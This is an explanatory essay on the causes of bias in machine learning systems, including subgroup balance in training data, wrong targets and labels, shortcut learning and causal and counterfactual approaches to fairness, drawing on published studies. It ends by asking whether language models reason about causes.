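Part of the remaining gap came from the test photographs. In police photographs, the face filled 25 to 45 per cent of the picture for most women and 45 to 70 per cent for most men, because women's faces tended to be smaller and their hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces. *Exploring Causes* describes an experiment in which researchers hid the outer parts of all the pictures, then paired each picture of a woman with one of a man that showed nearly the same area of face. For both Black and white people, the women's rate of false non-matches fell to the men's level or slightly below, even though the researchers had not retrained the program, which had learned mostly from pictures of men.

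Women still had more false matches, because the program gave higher similarity scores to pictures of two different women than to pictures of two different men. *Exploring Causes* concludes that women's faces are inherently more alike. But the program had been trained on more men than women, so it may have learned to tell men apart better. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, K.S. and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence against this explanation. The same pattern persisted after training on equal numbers of men and women. It also persisted when the researchers compared only pictures with neutral expressions, or only those with uncovered foreheads.

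On three of the four sets of photographs in that analysis, the threshold that gave men one false match in 100,000 comparisons gave women about one in 10,000. A police force or phone maker that used one threshold for everyone would therefore falsely match women about ten times as often as men.

### When does a group's share matter?

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a general rule. They used four datasets:

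- handwritten digits coloured red or green, which the model had to sort into odd and even;
- chest X-rays, in which it looked for fluid around the lungs;
- photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous;
- online comments, some of them abusive.

They split each dataset into two groups in several ways, such as by the patient's sex or age, the hospital equipment or the year of the comment. They first trained a model on a random sample, then continued training it on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points.

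For some groups, their share of the data in the second round of training made no difference to accuracy. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old people whether that round included no old people or only old people. But the skin model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on pictures from one source when the second round left that source out. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the estimated gain from raising a group's share from none of the data to all of it ranged from 0 to 0.14, depending on the group.

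The usual explanations, underrepresentation and poor initial performance, did not predict which groups would benefit from extra data. Patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays made up less than 20 per cent of the original sample, but adding more X-rays of such patients did not improve the model's performance on them. Some groups on which the original model did badly also gained almost nothing.

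Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of balancing the data depends on how the model represents the groups, an idea they call the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers (its "latent" representation), which the last layer uses to choose an answer. If healthy men and women have X-rays that produce similar lists, and so do men and women with fluid around the lungs, then what the last layer learns from men will also work for women. If the lists differ between the groups, the last layer needs examples of both.

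In the coloured-digit example, the model classified digits as odd or even, which requires some information about their shape but none about their colour. As expected, its representations of red and green digits were very similar, while those of digits above and below five were further apart. Training on more red digits and fewer green ones hardly affected accuracy on either colour, but reducing the share of digits below five sharply lowered accuracy on those digits.

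The hypothesis also fits the cut-off example in the previous section, where the students who passed had a different range of scores in each group. A small change in the groups' shares could move all the errors from one group to the other.

### What the theorem proves

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of their hypothesis. They measure the separation between two groups by the total variation distance, ε. Suppose someone picks any set of possible representations and works out how likely each group is to fall in it, looking only at examples with the same right answer. ε is the largest difference that any choice of set could give. It is 0 if the groups look identical to the model and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If two models differ only in the mix of groups used to train the last layer, then

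change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are sizes, without a sign. The reasoning is simple. If the groups look nearly the same to the model, any last layer will be about as accurate for each group as it is overall, give or take ε. Changing the last layer can therefore move a group's accuracy away from the overall accuracy by at most ε in one model and ε in the other. (This works if accuracy gives equal weight to each right answer, as the "balanced accuracy" in the experiments does.)

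The theorem implies that a group's share hardly matters if separation is low, but not that the share will matter if separation is high. It also assumes that the representations stay fixed, as they do when only the last layer changes. The limit it places on the change is loose at realistic distances. The digits above and below five had an average distance of 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 percentage points even with no change in overall accuracy. The colours were about half as far apart, so the theorem would allow a change of about 17 points, but there was almost none.

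Most of the support therefore comes from the experiments. Across the real datasets, groups that were further apart in the model's representations were more sensitive to their share of the data. The pattern held when Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93. To show that separation causes this sensitivity, they also trained a model to keep the groups closer together. This reduced the distance by about 13 per cent, and the effect of a group's share fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The drop is consistent with the hypothesis but too small to prove much.

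A more practical test used two large models for reading X-rays, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the new data by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. Balancing by sex or race did little, as expected from the distances. A hospital with a limited budget could measure these distances before deciding what data to collect.

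A model may still need data from a group even if changing that group's share of the data had no effect. In most of these experiments, the model had already seen both groups in its first round of training. The groups were also broad, and a model that is insensitive to the share of "non-white" patients may still need more examples of some people within that category. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their results as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

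### Where rebalancing helped

Balancing can work well. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that simple ways of balancing data did about as well as more elaborate methods at raising accuracy for the worst-served group, and Alloula and colleagues cite several other studies that found large improvements. Results may differ partly because these studies often define a group by both a feature and the correct answer, such as waterbirds photographed on land. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures are on water, a program can use the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. Training on equal numbers of each combination of bird and background makes that shortcut useless, but adding more pictures of land without regard to which birds are in them might not.

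*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* shows that balancing the data worked for one characteristic and failed for another. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cancerous from harmless skin lesions, using seven mixes of men and women that ranged from all male to all female. They drew five versions of each mix and used three training methods, making 105 training runs in all. Every mix contained as many cancerous lesions as harmless ones, and every test set contained equal numbers of men and women.

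With ordinary training, the networks did better for men when men made up 75 per cent or more of the data. With equal numbers of men and women, they did about equally well for both sexes, so balancing removed the gap here. The effect was asymmetric, though, because the networks also did equally well for both sexes when women made up 75 or 95 per cent of the data, and favoured women only when the data contained no men. The other two training methods, which were meant to reduce bias, helped little when most patients were men.

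Balancing the data by age, however, did not stop performance from declining for older patients. In another 45 training runs, Raumanns and colleagues used data with mostly younger patients, mostly older patients or equal numbers from five age groups. The networks always did best for patients aged 50 or under and generally did worse as age increased, although balanced data gave better results for patients in their seventies than mostly young data did. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin. If so, the gap reflects the difficulty of the task, and older patients may need *more* than an equal share of the data, or better pictures.

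These results come from small training sets of a few thousand images, and Raumanns and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Accuracy fell and the gaps between the sexes changed on pictures from two other collections. An earlier study of a commercial skin cancer program, trained on more than 150,000 images, most of them of men, found no significant difference between the sexes. This fits the point that a minority suffers less when the dataset is large enough to contain many examples of it.

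Other medical studies suggest that some conditions are harder to detect in one group than in another. Raumanns and colleagues cite a program that detected Alzheimer's disease better in women than in men after training on equal numbers of brain scans from each. *Pseudo AI Bias* (Zhai and Krajcik, 2022) describes research in which programs detected collapsed lungs better in men no matter how the researchers changed the training data, apparently because breast tissue hid part of the lungs in women's X-rays.

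### The wrong target and the wrong labels

A program can also disadvantage a group even when it has plenty of examples from that group and predicts exactly what its developers asked it to predict. American health systems used a commercial program to pick out patients who needed extra care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

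Suppose two patients have the same illness, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other will cost $7,000 because they find it harder to get appointments. If the program offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient gets it, even though both predictions are correct. More data on patients like the second would not help, because it would only make the predictions of their lower costs more reliable. The remedy is to predict something closer to illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

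Zhai and Krajcik call this case "pseudo AI bias" because, in their view, the score correctly reflected costs and the mistake was to interpret it as a measure of illness. They are right that no faulty calculation caused the harm. But the program was meant to find patients who needed care, so the doctors were using it as its sellers intended, and the choice of cost as the target was part of its design.

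Sometimes a program is trained to predict the right thing, but the labels it learns from are wrong. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using a program that classified breast X-rays as showing dense or non-dense tissue. The images came from machines made by Hologic (89 per cent), GE (8.3 per cent) and Fujifilm (2.7 per cent). Taking one manufacturer's images at a time, the researchers deliberately relabelled dense images as non-dense for 30 per cent of the patients in the second-densest of four categories.

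With correct labels, the program recognised about 92 per cent of the dense images from Hologic and Fujifilm machines. Wrong labels on the Fujifilm images reduced its success on those images to 75 per cent and hardly affected its success on the Hologic images. Wrong labels on the Hologic images also had little effect on Hologic's results as long as Stanley and colleagues used correct labels to set the threshold for calling an image dense. When they used the wrong labels to set the threshold too, the program recognised only 51.8 per cent of Hologic's dense images, the worst result for either group, even though Hologic images made up 89 per cent of the data. They had set the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms, and the wrong labels made many correct detections count as false alarms, so the threshold became too strict.

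Such errors also occur without anyone planting them. The labels in many large collections of chest X-rays come from software that reads doctors' reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. Two radiologists who checked samples from two collections often disagreed with the labels. Alloula and colleagues took their chest X-rays from one of these collections, MIMIC-CXR, so "accuracy" in their experiment partly means agreement with labels that may be wrong.

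### Is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020 an image made by a tool that sharpens blurry photographs circulated on Twitter. The tool had turned a blurry but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the tool made everyone look white because it was trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that training it on pictures from Senegal would have made everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and was co-leading Google's AI ethics team at the time, objected that the harms of machine learning do not come only from biased datasets.

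LeCun's prediction about Senegal is plausible, and the skin lesion experiments support the idea that changing the mix of people in the training data can change the errors. But new data would not solve another problem in his example, which is that many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurry picture. A tool that shows only one of them, without indicating uncertainty, will make up features for some people whatever pictures it learned from. Its designers could have made it show several possible faces, or decided not to build it.

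In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues that a model's design can add to the harm. Fixing the data is not enough, according to Hooker, because real data are messy and developers cannot foresee every feature that will cause trouble. One design choice is how long to train. Networks often learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for a small group than for a large one. Another is whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person, usually by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise. This may prevent the model from learning a pattern that appears in a few hundred records, while it still learns patterns that appear in millions. Because such choices affect how errors are distributed across groups, changing them may be an easier way to reduce harm than collecting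 data on everyone.

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, which appeared publicly in 2025, asks whether an algorithm itself can be biased. The title is a slogan from protests by British school leavers. The pandemic had cancelled their final exams in 2020, and officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given the pupils. The data included past results from every school, but if no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the algorithm could not give it to anyone there, however good their own record. Pupils at state schools in poor areas tended to lose marks, while those at private schools tended to gain them.

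Stinson argues that an algorithm is a set of rules *for a task*, and that the same rules can be fair for one task and unfair for another. The argument answers the common claim that algorithms are just mathematics. Sorting people alphabetically is harmless at a conference registration desk. But school boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so changing it would not have been a reasonable fix.

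Stinson also discusses k-means, a standard method for dividing data into a chosen number of clusters. It places a centre in each cluster to minimise the total squared distance between the data points and their nearest centres. Suppose a health authority uses it to place two clinics along a road where 45 people live at kilometre 0, another 45 at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 20. The best positions by this measure are kilometres 0 and 11. The five people at kilometre 20 would have to travel nine kilometres, and everyone else at most one.

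The data here are complete and correct, but the long journeys result from the data and the goal together, so the authority could help the five people by changing either one. If it counted each of them 18 times, to give the far end the same weight as the rest of the road, k-means would put the clinics at kilometres 5 and 20. If it left the data alone and minimised the average squared distance for whichever of the two groups was worse off, the clinics would be at kilometre 0 and about kilometre 15.9. The authority has to decide which solution is fairer to the people who live along the road.

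This makes the dispute between LeCun and Gebru partly about where to start. Someone who looks only at the data will not think of changing the goal, and someone who looks only at the algorithm may miss wrong labels. Stinson recommends separating the question of where a bias arises from the question of who is to blame for it. Engineers can be careless with data or design, and careful engineers can still produce a biased system.

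Stinson's boldest claim is that training for average accuracy is political in Winner's sense, because it is "strongly compatible with prioritizing the needs of the majority". The claim holds for the clinics, where serving the majority well means serving the five people badly. It is less convincing for the chest X-ray model that worked equally well for old people whatever their share of the second round of training, because the majority gained nothing at the minority's expense.

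## Is a correlation that predicts well the same as understanding?

Suppose a company's engineers have plenty of data on every group, correct labels and a sensible target. Their program's predictions are right on average for each group, yet one group still gets lower scores. The company can argue that the scores only reflect how the world is, just as a thermometer is not biased against Norway because it gives lower readings there than in Spain. On this view, anyone who dislikes the scores should change the world rather than the program.

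The defence has some force, since a low score is not an error if it is true. But it assumes that a program that predicts well has learned how the world works. The program may only have learned that two things tend to occur together (a correlation), not whether one causes the other. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on its training data or on similar test data, would reproduce any bias in those data.

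### Shortcuts

Some correlations hold in the training data but fail when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule that relies on such a correlation a shortcut. The usual tests miss shortcuts because the held-back examples contain the same accidental patterns as the training data.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

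At least three rules fitted the training pictures. A program could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures showed that shape was the right rule, so this is another case of underdetermination. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. A complaint about a shortcut, like a charge of bias, therefore depends on a standard, which here is what somebody wanted the program to learn.

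Shortcuts also occur in practice. One program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

Geirhos and colleagues also mention a hiring tool developed by Amazon that preferred men. Amazon had trained it on earlier hiring decisions, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer their sex from other details, such as the name of a women's college. This is a less clear case of a shortcut. If managers had favoured men and went on doing so, an applicant's sex would keep predicting their decisions, and the tool would never fail a test against those decisions. It would accurately model managers' decisions,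 which were the wrong thing to predict, just as the health-care program predicted costs instead of illness.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose by relying on a shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95 per cent of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

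They ran two similar experiments with existing data. In one, a network had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. In the other, a network had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Contradictions in the training data often contained words such as "never", which made these words a misleading clue. The table gives each network's accuracy on new examples, first on average and then for the combination of answer and clue on which it did worst.

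| Task | Misleading clue | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Sex | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negative words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The bird network had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Presumably it had memorised these exceptions and learned little from them that applied to new pictures.

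Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. They also applied a strong penalty on large parameters, which made it harder for the networks to memorise their training pictures. Accuracy for the worst group of birds rose to 84.6 per cent, and average accuracy was still 96.6 per cent. With the same penalty but the usual goal, accuracy for the worst group was only 21.3 per cent. So the pictures contained enough information to recognise most of the birds, and the change in the training goal made the difference.

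This method requires somebody to know about the misleading clue in advance and record it for every training picture. It may also fail if conditions change unexpectedly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that when researchers changed the mix of species within the small group of birds, most existing remedies for shortcuts became noticeably less accurate for their worst group, and the accuracy of one fell by about 35 per cent.

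### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. On one set of records, the chance that it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

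Another model in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

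The researchers knew how to correct the neural network's predictions for asthma. But they could not read the network, and they feared that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them fix it by changing one number. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. They found more patterns of the kind the researchers had feared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, and they suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care.

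### Seeing and intervening

The hospital needed to know how many patients with asthma would die if it sent them home, but its records showed how many died under the usual treatment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes these two questions. P(death | asthma) is the share of patients with asthma who die under the usual treatment. P(death | asthma, do(home)) is the share who would die if the hospital sent them home, whatever it would otherwise have done.

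In Pearl's approach, a causal model contains an equation for each thing that depends on something else. For the pneumonia patients, there might be two:

care = *f*(asthma, other factors)

death = *g*(asthma, care, other factors)

Intervening on care means replacing the first equation with a fixed value, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Here, the new equation would be "care = home" for everyone. The second equation stays the same, and the model then gives the expected number of deaths.

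Suppose that every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and 5 per cent of them die, compared with 11 per cent of other patients, but that 30 per cent of those with asthma would die at home. Then

P(death | asthma) = 5%

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 30%

A model can get the first figure exactly right and still be a dangerous guide to whom to send home. The records would look the same whether the second figure was 30 per cent or 3 per cent, because they contain nobody with asthma who stayed at home. More records of the same kind would not help. The doctors could recognise the problem only because they knew about asthma from elsewhere. An experiment that sent some of these patients home at random would measure the second figure, but it would be unethical.

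### The trained applicants whom nobody hires

The same distinction matters in hiring. Suppose that success in a job depends on training, and that 90 per cent of people with training succeed but only 30 per cent of those without it, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 80 per cent of applicants have had the training, and in group B, 40 per cent. An employer's program has no information about training and sees only each applicant's group. It learns the average for each group:

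A: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 78%

B: (0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 54%

Both figures, 78 per cent for A and 54 per cent for B, are correct, so the program has no statistical bias. But if the employer hires only people with a predicted chance of at least 60 per cent, it hires everyone in A and nobody in B. It turns away all the trained members of B, who have a 90 per cent chance of success, and hires all the untrained members of A, who have a 30 per cent chance. Once training is taken into account, no applicant has a chance of 78 or 54 per cent.

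The employer loses too. With 100 applicants from each group, it hires 100 people, and 78 succeed. If it hired everyone with training instead, it would hire 120 people, and 108 would succeed.

Better records would be enough to solve this part of the problem. If they included each person's training, an ordinary program trained for accuracy would find that training predicts success and that group membership adds nothing to the prediction, without any model of cause and effect. Someone could therefore argue that the program is only missing a fact and that the problem has little to do with causes.

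Knowledge of causes matters more when something changes. Suppose the government opens free training centres, and 80 per cent of B's applicants now have training, as in A. The true average for B rises to 78 per cent, but the program still predicts 54 per cent, because it learned that figure when fewer members of B had training. Someone who knows that training determines success can work out the new figure before anyone from B starts work. The program would need new records of how people from B perform, which the employer will not get as long as it rejects all of B's applicants. The company's claim that its program only reports how the world is would then be false, and the company might never find out.

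### When a correlation is good enough

Garzcarek and Steuer (2019) argue in *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* that when a decision helps some people and harms others, it is always biased to judge a person by features that are merely correlated with the behaviour in question. They hold that this is true even if the data represent the population perfectly, and they compare it to prejudice because the program applies experience with other people to an individual.

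The trained members of B are a good example of what they mean. Knowing a cause may make a prediction more accurate and more stable, but a program that predicted failure from people's training would still judge each person by what others have done. Ten in every 100 trained people fail, and the program could not tell which ten.

Correlations without a direct causal link can also be reliable. Yellow fingers do not cause lung cancer, but smoking causes both, so a doctor has good reason to examine a patient with yellow fingers more closely. The same correlation would be useless for preventing cancer, since washing the fingers would not help. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, makes a similar point about the finding that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often. An insurer should use this finding to estimate how much money to set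 aside, because the insurer is predicting what will happen under the usual treatment, but a hospital should not use it to decide whom to treat.

A common remedy for bias is to remove all information that identifies a person's group from a model's internal representation. Jones and Glocker prove that if future data resemble the training data, removing group information the model would otherwise have used also discards something that helps to predict the answer. Removing it can improve accuracy only if the correlation will weaken or disappear, as it would if access to training became equal. There may still be moral reasons to accept less accuracy.

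Causal relations can also change. If the employer buys new machines, the old training may no longer help anyone. People making a practical decision need to know whether a relation will survive the changes that are likely to happen, including any the decision itself causes. A causal model helps them work this out but does not guarantee that they get it right.

### Which causes may count?

Even a correct causal model does not show which decisions are fair. Suppose customers are prejudiced and buy less from saleswomen than from equally skilled salesmen. An accurate causal model would then include that being a woman lowers a person's sales. A shop that hired only men for this reason would be discriminating, even though it understood the causes correctly.

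Kusner and colleagues tried to build fairness into causal models. By their definition, a prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. More exactly, for every possible prediction *y*,

P(prediction would be *y* in group *a* | what is known about the person) = P(prediction would be *y* in group *b* | what is known about the person)

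One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but for reasons unrelated to aggression, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, drivers of that race pay too much, even though the insurer never considers race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race, because it can then work out how well a preference for red predicts aggression in each group. Leaving race out of the data may therefore make a program less fair.

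Checking a decision for counterfactual fairness takes three steps of reasoning. In the hiring example, suppose the most persistent 80 of every 100 people in A get the training, and the most persistent 40 of every 100 in B. Take an applicant from B who did not get the training.

1. Work out what the facts imply about her background. She is somewhere between 41st and 100th in persistence.
2. Change her group to A and leave her persistence as it was.
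3. Work out what would follow. In A, she would have had the training if she was 80th or higher, which covers 40 of the 60 possible places, so the probability is two thirds.

An employer that hires everyone with training rejects this applicant, but would probably have hired her if she had belonged to A. So this rule, which helped the trained members of B, is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues say the simplest way to pass their test is to use only facts that group membership does not influence, which here would mean persistence. If the employer could measure persistence and hired the 80 most persistent of every 100 people in each group, it would treat the groups alike. But it would also hire 40 untrained people from B, and only 12 of them would succeed unless it trained them first.

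The causal model does not determine who should bear the disadvantage of B's poorer access to training. An employer may say that it needs people who can do the job now and is not to blame for the lack of training. A government that is handing out free places on a course has much less reason to favour people who have already been trained. For such cases, researchers have proposed a variant of the test that, as Phenomenal World (2019) describes it, keeps only the effects of race that travel along paths "deemed 'fair'". Somebody must decide which paths these are. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) points out that the variant also assumes somebody already knows the correct causal diagram. Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which paths are acceptable, and that opposite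 causal models can fit the same data.

A well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much depends on the choice of paths. In the 1970s, its graduate school admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain that within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Suppose one department accepted 60 per cent of its applicants and another 20 per cent, regardless of sex. If 60 per cent of the men but only 37.5 per cent of the women applied to the first, the overall rates would be 44 and 35 per cent.

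Pearl treats the direct effect of sex on admission as discrimination, and separates it from the effect that passes through the choice of department. The admission figures do not settle whether that second effect is also unfair. The university could say that applicants chose freely. A critic could reply that schools had steered girls away from mathematics, or ask why the subjects women preferred had so few places.

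### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some philosophers think causal models of discrimination go wrong earlier, when they require changing a person's race or sex while keeping other things the same. In 2020, the US Supreme Court also described its test for sex discrimination at work this way, as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

Researchers cannot change an applicant's race, but they have found ways around this, such as sending employers similar CVs with different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more invitations to interview than those with Black-sounding names. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that such workarounds exist. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to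 see how people in New York treat him.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that this way of thinking reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. Like many scholars, Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is socially constructed, meaning that practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created the categories and gave them their significance. A person's race affects how an employer interprets their school, neighbourhood and clothes. So two applicants who differ "only" in race are not really the same in every other respect.

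Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the objection by examining modularity, an assumption of Pearl's method. Modularity means that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, which someone could change, at least in theory, without changing the others. The assumption works for a stone breaking a window, but not for things that partly constitute each other. In the northern hemisphere, August is part of summer, not a cause of it. Similarly, belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of it. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular diagram would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and that being Catholic still had the same other effects.

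They say the same about sex. In a society that thinks of mathematics as a male subject, this association is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Someone who tries to isolate the effect of sex from all such associations is left with only a bodily feature. Treating people badly because of a bodily feature with no social meaning would be irrational or mean, but it would not be the distinctive wrong that people call sex discrimination.

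Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, agree that race is socially constructed but think causal models can account for this. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet, but its redness still causes the bird to peck. In the same way, race can be a cause at a higher level of description, even though nobody can change it without changing some of the features that make it up. On this view, the experiment with names did show that race affected the invitations.

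A researcher who uses Mossé and colleagues' method has to state which features make up race and which are separate from it, and different answers can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a program gives lower scores to graduates of Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. If having studied there is one of the features that make up race in the United States, the program is penalising people for their race. If it is a separate qualification, the program may only be rating universities, rightly or wrongly. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice involves moral judgement, and they think it is an advantage that their method brings the choice into the open.

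Another proposal, *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), avoids the modularity assumption by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and describe how earlier circumstances would have had to be different. By contrast, according to an abstract on PhilPeople, a website for philosophers, Hu now argues that what race and sex cause depends partly on moral and political facts. If so, even a statement about the effects of race could not be purely neutral.

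Sending a hiring program the same CV under two names is still useful. If the scores differ, the program responds to names, and its makers need to explain why, whichever theory of race is correct. The philosophical dispute matters more when the scores are the same, because a program can ignore names and still penalise people for other things that are part of how a society treats their race.

### If a program only finds correlations, can it have values?

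The difference between correlation and understanding can also be used to argue that AI systems are value-neutral. The argument is that holding a value requires understanding what it is about, and a program that only exploits correlations understands nothing. It therefore holds no values, and any that people find in its outputs are their own.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a principle that gives this some support. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when simpler ones would do. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, for example, turned out to be smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the rule to machine learning and advise against crediting a program with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its results. By this rule, a chatbot that condemns cruelty may only be continuing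 a common pattern in its training texts, and a few such answers are poor evidence that it cares about anyone.

But this is a rule about evidence, and it does not prove that the ability is missing. Geirhos and colleagues say that neural networks may acquire high-level abilities. Researchers can look for these abilities by changing the conditions, as they did with the stars and moons. Such tests can help show whether present language models can reason about causes.

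Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the program does not endorse anything, which is what Pitt said about bridges. It would not make the program's effects or design neutral. A bench with bars is designed to keep people from sleeping on it, though it does not understand sleep. Similarly, the hiring program does not understand A, B or work, but somebody decided to judge applicants by their group and to reject everyone below 60 per cent.

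A program also wouldn't acquire values just by learning what causes what. A person can know exactly how training leads to success without caring who gets it.

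## Do present language models reason about causes, and does that make them less biased?

Doctors have written that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a chatbot that warns a hospital against sending home pneumonia patients with asthma may only be repeating what they wrote. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models reason about causes or only repeat such statements. The answer could matter for bias, because a program that can tell a cause from a coincidence might rely less on an applicant's sex or race.

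### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) is sceptical that language models reason about causes. In one of its examples, a person could learn that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements on many mountains or by reading it on Wikipedia. A language model learns it by reading, because its training text already contains the conclusions of other people's research. Observational data normally cannot show what an intervention would do without added causal assumptions, but the training text includes those assumptions as sentences.

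Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training loss. They admitted that proving this was hardly feasible, since it would mean tracing the facts back through the training data. In one test, they told models that A causes B and B causes C, then asked whether A causes C, using chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 answered 45 per cent of these questions correctly. GPT-4, tested later, answered all of them correctly, but it may have seen the questions, because an early version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained the model.

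Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more optimistic in the same year. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reports that Kıcıman's team showed that language models could match or beat the best earlier results on tests of causal reasoning. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes this success to the models having absorbed how scientists write about causes, which tracks real causes because the scientists understood them. A sceptic could mostly accept this explanation.

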